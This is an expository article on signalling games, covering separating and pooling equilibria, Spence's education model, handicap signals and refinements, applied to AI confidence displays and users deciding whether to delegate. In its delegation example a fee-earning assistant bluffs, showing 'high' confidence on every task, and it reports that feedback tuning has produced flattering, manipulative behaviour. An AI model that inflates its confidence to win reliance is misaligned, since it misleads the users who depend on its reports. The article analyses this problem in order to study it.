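# Signalling games and separating equilibria, with an application to AI confidence displays

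## What a signalling game is, and how an AI confidence display fits the model

A signalling game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It has two players, one of whom knows something that the other does not. The informed player, called the sender, makes a choice that the other player, called the receiver, can see. The receiver infers what she can about the hidden information from that choice, then acts. Economists have applied the model to job applicants, used cars and insurance, and biologists have applied it to animal displays.

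*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) opens with three ordinary examples: the framed degree in a doctor's office, a celebrity's endorsement of a cosmetic, and a telephone message from an old friend. Each lets an observer infer something, but the grounds for trusting the inference differ. A doctor faces heavy penalties for misrepresenting her credentials. A celebrity may lose some reputation if the product works badly, though the manufacturer has probably paid for the praise. Leaving a phone message takes almost no money or effort, whatever it says.

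AI confidence displays are another example. A confidence display is any indication, beside an answer or within it, of how likely the answer is to be right, such as a percentage, a label like "high confidence" or a hedge like "I think". The user sees the display and has to decide whether to rely on the answer, usually without seeing what the display is based on. How much she should believe the display depends on what the assistant would have shown if the answer had been less likely to be right, and signalling games are a way to work that out.

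### The order of play

The game has three steps. First, chance (game theorists say "nature") draws the sender's type t, which is the sender's private information, from a list of possible types with probabilities p(t) that both players know. Second, the sender sees t and picks a signal s. Third, the receiver, who sees s but not t, takes an action a. The sender then receives a payoff u(t, s, a) and the receiver a payoff v(t, s, a), each of which may depend on the type, the signal and the action.

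Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, illustrate the sequence with a used car. The owner knows whether the car is good (a "peach") or bad (a "lemon"), and the buyer has only a prior probability. The owner cannot prove the car's quality directly but can offer a warranty of up to four months, and the buyer responds with a price. If buyers moved first, by posting a menu of warranties and prices for the owner to pick from, economists would call the arrangement screening, and it can have different equilibria.

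### Strategies, beliefs and equilibrium

A strategy is a complete plan covering every case that might arise. The sender's strategy gives, for each type, the probability of sending each signal, σ(s | t). The receiver's gives, for each signal, the probability of taking each action, α(a | s). Between seeing the signal and acting, the receiver forms a belief μ(t | s), the probability she assigns to type t after signal s. Bayes' rule fixes that belief:

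μ(t | s) = σ(s | t) p(t) / Σ σ(s | t′) p(t′), with the sum running over all types t′.

The numerator is the probability that the sender is of type t and sends s, and the denominator is the probability that a sender of any type sends s. Suppose half of all used cars are peaches, every peach owner offers a warranty, and a quarter of lemon owners do too. A buyer who sees a warranty should believe the car is a peach with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. A car without a warranty is certainly a lemon, because every peach owner offers one.

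The receiver's belief depends on the sender's strategy, and the sender's best signal depends on how the receiver will respond to it, so an equilibrium has to determine both together. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each type of sender sends only signals that maximise its expected payoff given the receiver's strategy; the receiver responds to every signal with an action that maximises her expected payoff given her belief; and her beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

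Bayes' rule doesn't apply when nobody sends the signal, because the denominator is then zero. Nash equilibrium, an older and weaker concept, requires only that each player's strategy be a best response to the other's, so it doesn't restrict how the receiver would respond to such a signal. As Kreps and Sobel put it, she could threaten to "blow up the world", and because the threat keeps every type from sending the signal, she would never have to carry it out. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules this out by requiring her response to be the best one under some belief about who sent the signal, but it leaves that belief open. A buyer may, for example, believe that any owner who offers an unusual warranty has a lemon. This is an off-path belief, one about a signal that nobody sends in equilibrium, so the buyer never sees evidence against it.

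Equilibria differ in how much the receiver learns. In a separating equilibrium, different types send different signals, so she can infer the type from the signal. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, so she keeps her prior belief. In a partially separating equilibrium, some types may share a signal while others send their own, or one type may randomise, as the lemon owners did above. The signal then changes the receiver's belief but doesn't always reveal the type. These terms describe equilibria, not signals. A three-month warranty can reveal a car's quality in one equilibrium and be uninformative in another, even with the same cars, repair bills and buyers.

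### Where the theory came from

The philosopher David Lewis studied signals between people who have no reason to mislead each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his book *Convention* (1969) took David Hume's idea that people can fall into a mutually useful pattern without ever agreeing on it, and recast it using Thomas Schelling's game theory. *David Lewis on Convention*, by Lepore and Stone, sets out his best-known example. The sexton of a Boston church knows whether British troops are coming by land or by sea, and hangs one or two lanterns in the belfry for Paul Revere, who must place the defences. "One if by land, two if by sea" works if both men follow it, and the reverse code would work equally well. If they follow different codes, both get nothing. The lanterns therefore have no meaning apart from the two men's expectations of each other. Even that meaning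 is coarse, because one lantern could equally be a report that the troops are coming by land or an instruction to defend the land side.

Economists came to the subject through conflicts of interest. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot observe how productive an applicant will be and pays according to what she infers from the applicant's education. Every applicant wants her to think well of him. Education can still sort applicants if the able ones need less effort, time and money to acquire it. If everyone needed the same amount, everyone would acquire the same education and the employer would learn nothing from it. The employer's beliefs determine the wages she offers, the wages determine how much education people acquire, and the productivity of those she hires then confirms or upsets her beliefs. In equilibrium, it confirms them, and the cycle repeats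 unchanged. Her beliefs need to be accurate only for the levels of education she actually sees. Her beliefs about other levels go untested, like the off-path beliefs of the later theory.

Two years after Spence, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that ornaments such as the peacock's plumage are "handicaps": they endanger the male, and that danger makes them reliable evidence of his quality. The idea met heavy criticism until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model that he took to vindicate it. It then became the standard account of honest signals in biology. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen's model did not vindicate Zahavi's idea. In the model, each further increase in display is more costly for a low-quality male than for a high-quality one, so each male displays as much as his condition can bear. Selection therefore favours efficient signals, whereas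 Zahavi had argued that signals must be wasteful. Penn and Számadó add that later theoretical work found that the costs honest signallers actually incur are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty.

If only wasteful signals could be honest, no confidence display could be believable, because showing "90%" takes no more effort than showing "40%". Penn and Számadó defend a different view, in which honesty depends on how the prospects of the different types differ, including what a low type could lose by imitating a high one.

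### An assistant as the sender

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, apply this model to an AI agent that reports its confidence and a user who decides whether to delegate a task to it. The agent has a general level of ability, is either honest or strategic, and privately observes its probability of success before each task. With a single task and a strategic agent, the type is the probability that the agent will get the task right, the signal is the confidence display, and the receiver is the user, who either delegates the task or does it herself. In *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026) instead have the user choose between accepting the AI's output and verifying it.

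The type is the assistant's private estimate of its chance of success, not the outcome. An assistant with a 90% chance of success still fails one time in ten, so a single failure after a confident display does not prove that the display was dishonest. Arghal and colleagues also assume that the private estimate is accurate, which lets them attribute any gap between estimate and display to incentives. In real systems, the estimate can be wrong or the display can differ from it.

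Spence used "signal" for features that the sender can alter and "index" for those the sender can't. For a job applicant, education is a signal and age is an index. For a user facing one answer, the model's name and version work like an index. She may learn a good deal from them about the model's average accuracy, but they are the same for good answers and bad ones. Only something that can vary from answer to answer can help her tell those apart.

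A language model could count as a sender in a signalling game even if it does not deliberately choose its signals. Spence remarked that someone acquiring an education need not think of herself as signalling, since she only has to respond to the wages on offer. Lepore and Stone make a similar point about honeybees, whose dances guide other bees to nectar although individual bees may have little alternative but to dance as they do. Biologists model such behaviour as inherited rules, and the rules that natural selection settles on are also Nash equilibria. Training could play the role of natural selection for a language model. If raters prefer confident answers, training on their ratings will favour confident displays, whether or not anyone intended it. Arghal and colleagues stress that an agent's motive to win engagement or revenue need not be malicious or explicitly designed, and point to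 evidence that tuning on human feedback has produced manipulative and flattering behaviour. However, training does not guarantee a best response, so a model may bluff (display high confidence when success is unlikely) more or less often than it would in equilibrium.

### Forms of display, and two ways to judge them

The simplest displays are numbers, such as percentages or scores from 1 to 10. Others use ordered phrases running from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", or include a hedge in the sentence itself ("it might be the case that"). Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, surveyed 53 publications on how language models express uncertainty and found that 61% of the methods used numbers, while only 19% included hedges as a fluent part of the answer. Designers can also show uncertainty graphically. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating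 Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, compared numerical and visual versions.

Words express confidence less precisely than numbers. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used and understood "possible" to cover probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Numbers can be imprecise too, since people round, and a listener may take a figure like 65% as more exact than the evidence allows. In a signalling game, as with the lanterns, a display conveys whatever a receiver who knows the sender's habits can infer from it, regardless of its ordinary meaning. A user who has learned that an assistant writes "possible" only when it has a 40% chance of being right loses no information because the word is vague. Most users do not know an assistant's habits that well, so the form of the display matters more for them than it does in the theory.

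Calibration is the usual standard for numerical displays. A display is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it attaches a given figure, the share of right answers equals that figure: of the answers marked 45%, 45 in 100 should be right. Researchers often summarise departures from this ideal by the expected calibration error. They sort N answers into bins B₁, B₂ and so on by stated confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to bin size:

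ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|.

A system that is right 65% of the time and attaches "65%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, because all its answers fall into one bin and the gap between confidence and accuracy there is zero. But the user learns no more about any single answer from this display than she would from the system's average record. The display lacks discrimination, the capacity to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Arghal and colleagues use a simple measure of discrimination, which is the mean confidence shown on right answers minus the mean shown on wrong ones. The difference is zero here because every answer shows the same confidence.

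A second system might show 90% confidence on half its answers and 40% on the other half, and be right at exactly those rates. It too is right 65% of the time overall, and it is just as well calibrated. But its mean displayed confidence is about 0.75 on its right answers and 0.47 on its wrong ones, a difference of 0.27.

A display can also discriminate without being calibrated. Suppose the second system showed 99% and 80% where it now shows 90% and 40%. Both figures would be too high, but a user who knew the pattern could convert them back to 90% and 40% without losing information. A user who took them at face value would rely too much on the less accurate half of the answers. In signalling terms, a display separates types if it gives them different signals, whatever the labels, while calibration concerns whether the labels can be read literally.

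### Whether to delegate

Round numbers can illustrate the payoffs in *The Confidence Game*. A finished task is worth 10 to the user, and a failed one is worth nothing. If she does the task herself, she always succeeds, but the effort reduces her payoff by 4, to 6. If she delegates it, she pays the assistant a fee of 1 whether or not it succeeds. Half of the tasks are easy for the assistant, with a success probability of 0.9, and half are hard, with a success probability of 0.4. The assistant knows which kind it faces, but the user knows only the proportions.

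If she believes that the assistant will succeed with probability q, delegating is worth 10q − 1 on average. That exceeds 6 when q is above 0.7. This figure is her reliance threshold, the probability of success above which she does better by relying on the assistant. With r for the value of the task, e for the effort and c for the fee, the general formula is

q* = 1 − (e − c) / r.

The numerator is what she saves by delegating, here 3, and the denominator is what she loses if the assistant fails. Increasing this loss without changing the saving moves the threshold closer to 1. At a value of 100 instead of 10, it would be 0.97. The threshold can also be stated as a belief about the type. If she thinks the task is easy with probability μ, the chance of success is 0.4 + 0.5μ, which exceeds 0.7 when μ exceeds 0.6.

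Without any information, she puts μ at 0.5 and the chance of success at 0.65. Delegating would then bring her 5.5, less than the 6 she gets by doing a task herself, so she does every task herself. The constant "65%" display is calibrated, but it would leave her in the same position.

Now suppose the assistant displays "high" on easy tasks and "low" on hard ones, and she believes the display. She delegates the easy tasks, which are worth 10 × 0.9 − 1 = 8 to her, and does the hard ones herself for 6, so her average rises to 7. The assistant also gains, because it earns the fee on half the tasks, an average of 0.5, instead of nothing.

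This arrangement is not an equilibrium. If the user delegates after "high" and not after "low", the assistant earns a fee of 1 by displaying "high" and 0 by displaying "low", whatever its chances of success. An assistant whose only income is the fee therefore displays "high" every time. That display is accurate on easy tasks, but on hard tasks it leads the user to delegate and get 3, when they would get 6 by doing the work themselves.

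A user who still believes the display then delegates everything and averages 5.5, less than she would get with no assistant. A user who understands the assistant's incentives applies Bayes' rule. The assistant now shows "high" equally often for easy and hard tasks, so seeing it leaves her belief at her prior of 0.5. The chance of success is therefore 0.65, and she does the work herself.

| Display and response | User's average payoff | Assistant's average payoff |
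|---|---|---|
| Honest display, user follows it | 7 | 0.5 |
| Always "high", user follows it | 5.5 | 1 |
| Always "high", user sees through it | 6 | 0 |

The last row is a pooling equilibrium. It requires an off-path belief, because the user must also refuse to delegate if "low" ever appears. Any belief that puts the chance of an easy task at 0.6 or less after "low" supports this refusal, and her prior of 0.5 qualifies. Both the user and the assistant are worse off than under the honest display, and the assistant's knowledge of which tasks are easy goes unused. Better calibration would not help, because the user would still do all the work herself if the assistant replaced its constant "high" with a constant and perfectly accurate "65%". She needs displays that differ between easy and hard tasks, and an assistant that loses something when it shows the wrong one, perhaps through a fine for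 confident errors.

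## When different types choose different signals

An assistant that collects the same fee for every delegated task has no reason to display "low" when a task is hard. Displays can separate easy tasks from hard ones only if, on each kind of task, the assistant does at least as well with the matching display as with the other one. Economists call such requirements incentive constraints. Suppose a low type L sends signal s and a high type H sends signal s′, and let a and a′ be the receiver's best responses once she knows which type she faces. The constraints are

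u(L, s, a) ≥ u(L, s′, a′)

u(H, s′, a′) ≥ u(H, s, a).

The upper line keeps the low type from imitating the high one, and the lower line makes the high type's signal worth sending. Often both types gain the same amount B from being taken for the high type. If C(L) and C(H) are the extra costs of the high signal to each of them, the two constraints combine into

C(H) ≤ B ≤ C(L).

In the delegation example, B is the fee of 1, and displaying "high" costs the assistant nothing on any task, so the left-hand inequality holds and the right-hand one fails.

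### Spence's education example

Spence illustrated the constraints with a job market in which less productive workers each produce 1 and more productive workers each produce 2. Acquiring y units of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else, because she believes that is what they produce.

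Since the wage changes only at y*, workers have no reason to choose any level of education except 0 and y*. A less productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, so he goes without if y* is above 1. A more productive worker gets 2 − y*/2 with education and 1 without it, so he acquires it if y* is below 2. Any cut-off between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. At 1.5, for example, a less productive worker would get 0.5 with education instead of 1 without it, while a more productive worker gets 1.25 with it. A cut-off of 0.8 would be too low, because a less productive worker would get 1.2 with education. A cut-off of 2.5 would be too high, because a more productive worker would get only 0.75 with it. Within the range, what the employer learns about the people she hires confirms her belief, so the constraints alone do not determine which cut-off she will use.

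If education costs the two groups a₁y and a₂y, the range becomes 1/a₁ < y* < 1/a₂. It shrinks as the costs move closer together and disappears when they are equal. Education then conveys no information about productivity, as Spence concluded, though workers might still acquire it. Suppose both groups are the same size, education costs everyone y, and the employer treats anyone below the cut-off as unproductive and anyone who reaches it as average. Everyone will then meet any cut-off below 0.5, because doing so raises their wage from 1 to 1.5.

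Separation requires a signal's cost to differ between types, but that isn't enough. Spence pointed out that if education came only in lumps of one unit and three units, neither amount would separate the workers. Three units cost a productive worker 1.5, more than the extra wage of 1. One unit costs a less productive worker exactly the extra wage, so it doesn't set the productive workers apart. An assistant with only a few confidence labels could have the same problem if the loss attached to each label were either too small to deter bluffing or too large to be worth risking on an easy task.

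### The single-crossing condition

With many types and signals, checking every possible imitation separately would be tedious. The single-crossing condition makes most of the checks unnecessary. In Sobel's formulation, it requires that whenever s′ is a higher signal than s and t′ is a higher type than t,

u(t, s, a) ≤ u(t, s′, a′) implies u(t′, s, a) < u(t′, s′, a′).

If a lower type is willing to move to a higher signal in return for a better response, every higher type must strictly prefer to do so.

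The name comes from a diagram with the signal on the horizontal axis and the receiver's response on the vertical axis. An indifference curve joins all the combinations that leave a given type equally well off. When signals are costly and higher responses are welcome, the curve slopes upwards, and its slope is the improvement in response that would just compensate the sender for one more unit of signal:

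slope = −(∂u/∂s) / (∂u/∂a).

The condition holds if this slope falls as the type rises. Riley (2001), in *Silver Signals*, notes that when the payoff is a wage minus the cost of education, the slope is the marginal cost of education. In Spence's example, it is 1 for less productive workers and 1/2 for more productive ones. Two lines with these slopes cross only once. To the right of the crossing, any combination of education and wage between the lines is better than the crossing point for a more productive worker and worse for a less productive one, which makes separation possible.

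A signal can also involve accepting risk instead of exerting effort. Riley's other main example is insurance, where buyers know more about their own risks than the company does. A buyer with a 10% chance of a loss will pay up to about 10 cents for another dollar of cover, and one with a 30% chance up to about 30 cents (somewhat more in both cases if they dislike risk and are not yet fully covered). A cheap policy with a large deductible can therefore attract only low-risk buyers, who reveal their type by accepting a deductible they are less likely to have to pay. A penalty for confident errors would work on an AI assistant in much the same way, since the assistant would incur it more often on hard tasks than on easy ones.

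Types can also differ in how much they value the response. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) discusses the biologist H. C. J. Godfray's model of nestlings begging for food, in which calling may attract predators equally whether or not the chick is hungry. Begging can still separate the chicks, because food is worth more to a hungry one. Spence's conclusion about equal costs therefore depends on his assumption that all workers value a higher wage equally. For an assistant that earns a flat fee, neither the cost of the signal nor the value of the response differs between types.

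### Building the equilibrium one type at a time

Sobel shows how to construct a separating equilibrium for any finite number of types. He assumes that all types want the highest possible response and dislike higher signals, that single-crossing holds, and that the receiver's best response rises with the type. He also assumes that some signal is so costly that even the highest type would rather be taken for the lowest than send it. The construction starts at the bottom:

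1. The lowest type chooses the signal it would choose if the receiver already knew its type. She cannot think any worse of it, so it gains nothing by spending more.
2. The next type chooses its best signal among those that the lowest type would not want to imitate.
3. Each later type does the same, taking account of the type just below it.

Checking one neighbour at a time is enough because of single-crossing. If a type does not want to copy the signal of the type above it, no lower type will want to either. The receiver also needs a response to signals that nobody sends, and Sobel assumes that she attributes a signal between two equilibrium levels to the lower of the two types.

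Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, uses a version of Spence's model that makes the steps easy to calculate. A worker of productivity θ who acquires education s and earns wage a has a payoff of a − s/θ, and the employer pays him what she expects him to produce. The lowest type acquires no education. Each later type needs just enough to leave the type below it indifferent about imitating:

sₖ = sₖ₋₁ + (θₖ − θₖ₋₁) θₖ₋₁.

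For productivities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the results are as follows.

| Productivity and wage | Education | Cost of education | Payoff | Payoff if the employer could see productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

Economists call this the least-cost separating equilibrium. In any other separating equilibrium, at least one type acquires more education than the table shows and no type acquires less, so no sender is better off in any of them.

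An assistant's chance of success can take any value between 0 and 1, so a percentage display calls for a continuum of types. George Mailath worked out that case in 1987. As Sobel reports, the signals then come from a differential equation, and the job market shows why. Take two workers with productivities θ and θ′, where θ′ is the higher. To deter the less productive one, the difference in their education must be at least θ(θ′ − θ). For the more productive one to find it worthwhile, the difference can be at most θ′(θ′ − θ). With productivities of 1 and 2, these are Spence's limits of 1 and 2. As the two workers become more alike, the limits close in on each other, until education has to rise at exactly one rate:

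ds/dθ = θ, so s(θ) = (θ² − 1)/2 when the lowest productivity is 1.

The employer no longer has a range of cut-offs that would work. Separation also requires more education. A worker of productivity 4 now needs 7.5 units instead of 6, because he has to set himself apart from workers who are only slightly less able and find education almost as easy.

### When the scale runs out

The highest types can't separate if no available signal is costly enough. Suppose the four levels in the table have equal numbers of workers and nobody can acquire more than 4.2 units of education. A worker of productivity 4 can't reach the 6 units that would set him apart. In the resulting equilibrium, workers of productivity 3 and 4 both acquire 4.2 units and earn their average product, 3.5. After costs, workers of productivity 3 are left with 2.1, slightly more than the 2 they would get without the cap. Workers of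 productivity 2 would get only 1.4 by joining them, so they stay at 1 unit, which gives them 1.5. The employer can still identify everyone in the lower half, but she can't tell the best workers from the second best.

Cho and Sobel (1990) proved a general version of this pattern in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*. Under single-crossing and a restriction on off-path beliefs, lower types separate and any pooling happens at the maximum signal. If several types shared a lower signal, the highest of them could reveal itself by sending a slightly higher one. Every type separates when the maximum signal is costly enough. This holds whenever the second-highest type would rather be taken for the lowest type than send the maximum signal and be taken for the highest.

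The strongest signal an assistant can send on a confidence display is limited by the most it can lose by being wrong after showing its top figure, rather than by the 100% mark on the scale. If this loss is small, the assistant may show the same top figure for tasks it will almost certainly get right and for tasks that are merely promising. This causes trouble for a user whose reliance threshold is high. At a threshold of 0.97, she needs to distinguish a 99% chance of success from a 90% chance, but the assistant may show the same figure for both.

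### Who pays for separation

Every worker in the table except the least productive is worse off than if the employer could see his productivity. The most productive worker gives up 1.5 of his wage of 4 so that the employer will not mistake him for someone less able. Sobel notes that senders signal more than they would if their type were known, even when they value some of the signal for its own sake, as when people enjoy studying. But an able worker needs no extra education if the amount he would choose anyway is already more than the type below him would find worth copying.

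Signalling can even leave every worker worse off than in a market without it. Suppose that half of the workers in Spence's two-group example produce 1 and half produce 2. Without signals, everyone would earn 1.5. With separation, the less productive earn 1, and the more productive keep 2 − y*/2 after education costs, which is below 1.5 for every cut-off that separates the groups. No worker can avoid the loss by acting alone, because a productive worker who gave up his education would be paid as an unproductive one. The more productive workers can gain from signalling if they are a small enough share of the workforce. If they make up a fifth of it, the wage without signals is only 1.2, and a cut-off of 1.1 leaves them with 1.45, while the less productive still lose because they earn 1 instead of 1.2.

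The burden can also fall unequally on people who are equally able. Spence considered men and women with the same distribution of productivity and the same costs of education. An employer who judges the two groups separately could settle on an education cut-off of 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women. After the cost of education, productive men would keep 1.45 and productive women 1.05. Experience with each group would confirm the employer's beliefs about it. Similarly, users could come to demand more proof from one company's assistant than from an equally accurate one made by another company.

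Education adds nothing to output in this example, so raising the cut-off only uses up more time and effort. Whether separation is worthwhile depends on what the receiver can do with the information. In the delegation example, honest displays raise the combined payoff of user and assistant from 6 to 7.5 per task, so they are worthwhile if keeping them honest uses up less than 1.5 per task. A fine that the assistant paid to the user would use up none of that gain, because it would only move money from one to the other.

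### Why an honest signal can be cheap

In the constraint C(H) ≤ B ≤ C(L), only C(L), the cost of a false signal, deters imitation. The honest sender's cost, C(H), cannot exceed B but has no lower limit. Spence's example ties the two costs together, since a signal that costs an impostor y costs an honest worker y/2, but signalling does not require this.

Lachmann and colleagues describe an extreme case in which honest signalling has no cost. Suppose that an animal can signal any quality up to its true quality at no cost, but that signalling anything higher kills it. Every animal will then signal its true quality. Costs do not have to jump like this. For honesty to be the best choice, a slight exaggeration must cost an animal at least as much as it gains from a better response. Below its true quality, the cost can stay close to zero. The cost of an honest signal can therefore be arbitrarily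 small if the cost curve turns upwards sharply enough at the animal's true quality, but it increases as the turn becomes more gradual.

This counts against a strict reading of Zahavi's handicap principle, but less against Grafen's work. In his model, signals are honest on the condition that extra display costs weak males more, which is a biological version of the single-crossing condition. Lachmann and colleagues gave Grafen's game a different cost function and obtained an equilibrium in which honest signals cost less than 0.01. The displays in Grafen's model are therefore costly because of the cost function he assumed, which may be realistic for some animals. A peacock's body, for example, limits how the cost of a tail can vary with its length, and Lachmann and colleagues expect honest signals to remain costly in such cases.

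Lachmann and colleagues contrast the peacock with the male sparrow, whose black bib indicates how well he fights. The bib costs almost nothing to grow, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength. A peahen can't punish a deceptive male this way, because the quality of his genes shows only later, in her offspring. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict cheap signals where the two sides' interests coincide or where receivers can verify the claim, and costly signals elsewhere. Bergstrom and Lachmann found in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap* that honest signals between close relatives, whose interests partly coincide, can cost nothing, and that everyone involved does better with them than with the costly signals of earlier models.

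A drawback of punishment by receivers is that they punish a sender for what they think he signalled. If sparrows often misread each other's bibs, honest birds will have to fight too. A confidence display has a similar problem even when the user reads it perfectly. An assistant that honestly displays 90% will sometimes be wrong, and a penalty for confident errors will apply to those errors too, so the assistant will lose something by being honest unless a reward offsets the penalty.

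Receiver-imposed costs also have the advantage that the sender can't reduce them alone. Lachmann and colleagues point out that when the cost lies in producing the signal, natural selection favours any less costly way of producing it, and a series of such innovations could destabilise honest signalling.

### When a signal becomes cheap for everyone

Generative AI is an innovation of this sort for written job applications. Separation can continue when a signal becomes cheaper. If education in Spence's example became ten times cheaper for both groups, the cut-off would have to lie between 10 and 20 units instead of 1 and 2, and productive workers would spend as much on education as before. Separation fails if the signal can't reach that level, or if the cheaper method removes the difference between the types' costs.

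Partly narrowing the cost gap between types can hurt productive workers even if separation survives. Suppose a new tool cuts the less productive workers' cost from y to 0.6y and leaves the others' cost at 0.5y. The lowest cut-off that deters imitation rises from 1 to about 1.67, and a productive worker's best payoff falls from 1.5 to about 1.17. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) studies this effect in a model where companies sell AI assistance to people who want to show their ability. The tools help both types but save the less able more effort. Able senders then have to produce more to stand out, and the extra work can outweigh what the tools save them, even though the receiver still learns everyone's ability. If standing out becomes too costly, both types may submit the same work.

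Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each was tailored to the job, and they counted near-copies of a worker's other proposals as not tailored at all. They estimated effort from the time between a worker's first click on the job post and his application. This time averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

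In that earlier period, proposals worked much as Spence's theory predicts. The same worker wrote more tailored proposals when he spent more time on them, and hired workers who had spent more time were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A proposal one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering his price by $25.67.

By spring 2024, the equivalent price cut was $14.85. Freelancer.com had introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and proposals written with it scored 11.88 on average, compared with 5.16 for proposals before ChatGPT. AI-written proposals that took more time tended to score lower. Before ChatGPT, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance that a hired worker would complete the job with five stars. Afterwards the relationship was practically zero, although effort itself still predicted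 success. Scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer learn much about a worker from them.

A before-and-after comparison can pick up other changes. Here, for example, applications per job more than doubled, and a larger share came from newcomers. The timing still supports Galdin and Silbert's explanation, because employers' response to good proposals began to weaken after ChatGPT's release and weakened further when the platform added its own tool. The $14.85 is harder to explain, because by then a better proposal no longer predicted better work. Perhaps employers had not fully updated their beliefs.

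Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of losing the signal completely by fitting a model to data from before ChatGPT and simulating the same market without informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to ask for more money, and without informative proposals they had no way to justify it. Average wages fell by 5% and workers' total gains from the market fell by 4%, while employers gained slightly because lower pay more than made up for weaker hires. The actual effects by 2024 were probably smaller, because employers were still giving proposals some weight.

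*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments on cover letters, in which language models improved weaker applicants' letters the most. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters, so they did not lead to more interviews. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good letters written by people more highly.

An AI assistant's confident tone has always been this easy to produce. When AI makes a signal too easy to produce, employers can look for another that it makes less easy. In Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, an article from Dartmouth's business school, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. Vaccari's model includes evidence of this sort, such as a supervised work trial, which able senders find much easier to provide than others do. If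 receivers can examine enough of this evidence, it deters imitation by itself. But smaller increases in required verification can leave receivers knowing less than before, because in some cases they lead the AI provider to stop serving able customers who reveal their ability and to serve less able ones who blend in with them.

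## Which equilibrium to expect when there are many

In Spence's two-group example, any cut-off between 1 and 2 units of education separates the workers, so there is a continuum of separating equilibria. The employer's off-path beliefs sustain each of them. At a cut-off of 1.5, a productive worker could save effort by stopping at 1.2 units, which is more than an unproductive worker would find worth acquiring. He doesn't stop there because the employer would take him for unproductive and pay him 1.

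Pooling equilibria also form a continuum. Suppose half the workers are productive, everyone acquires the same education ŷ, and the employer believes anyone with a different amount is unproductive. She pays 1.5, the average product. An unproductive worker who conforms gets 1.5 − ŷ, and his best alternative is to skip education and earn 1. He therefore conforms if ŷ is at most 0.5, and so does a productive worker, who finds education easier. Any ŷ from 0 to 0.5 can be an equilibrium.

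Perfect Bayesian equilibrium alone therefore predicts little. According to Sobel, the equilibria of standard signalling games share only two properties. The lowest type gets at least what it would get if the receiver knew its type, and higher types never send lower signals than lower types do. In the 1980s, economists began to look for refinements, which are extra conditions that rule out equilibria that depend on implausible off-path beliefs.

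### Beer and quiche

Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, proposed several such conditions, including the intuitive criterion, and applied them to a game about breakfast. A man is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. He has beer or quiche for breakfast while a stranger watches, and she then decides whether to fight him. Strong men prefer beer and weak men prefer quiche. The man gets 1 for having his favourite breakfast and 2 for avoiding a fight. The stranger gets 1 if she fights a weak man or leaves a strong man alone, and 0 otherwise, so she fights when she thinks he is more likely weak than strong.

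| Man and breakfast | His payoff if she leaves him alone | His payoff if she fights |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, beer | 3 | 1 |
| Strong, quiche | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, beer | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, quiche | 3 | 1 |

The types can't separate by each choosing the breakfast he prefers. The stranger would then fight every quiche eater, and a weak man would switch to beer, which would give him 2 instead of 1. But there are two kinds of pooling equilibrium. In one, everyone drinks beer and the stranger would fight anyone who ate quiche. In the other, everyone eats quiche and the stranger would fight anyone who drank beer. She fights nobody in either equilibrium, because 90% of the men are strong. The quiche equilibrium looks odd, since it requires her to believe that a man who drinks beer is probably weak.

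The intuitive criterion makes that objection precise. Its definition uses u*(t), type t's payoff in the equilibrium being examined, and s, a signal that no type sends in that equilibrium.

1. Exclude every type that would get less than u*(t) from sending s, even if the receiver chose the action it likes best among those that are best responses to some belief.
2. Require the receiver to believe that s came from one of the remaining types, if there are any. The equilibrium fails if one of them would then get more than u*(t) from s, even under the least favourable belief she could still hold.

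In the quiche equilibrium, a weak man gets 3 and could get at most 2 from beer, so step 1 excludes him. A strong man gets 2 and could get 3. The stranger must therefore conclude that a beer drinker is strong and leave him alone. Strong men then gain by switching to beer, so the equilibrium fails. In the beer equilibrium, the strong man already gets 3 and could only lose by switching. The criterion therefore requires the stranger to believe that a quiche eater is weak. The equilibrium relies on that same belief, so it survives. Wolitzky describes the reasoning as a speech that the deviating sender could make: only certain types could gain from this signal, so you should believe that I am one of them.

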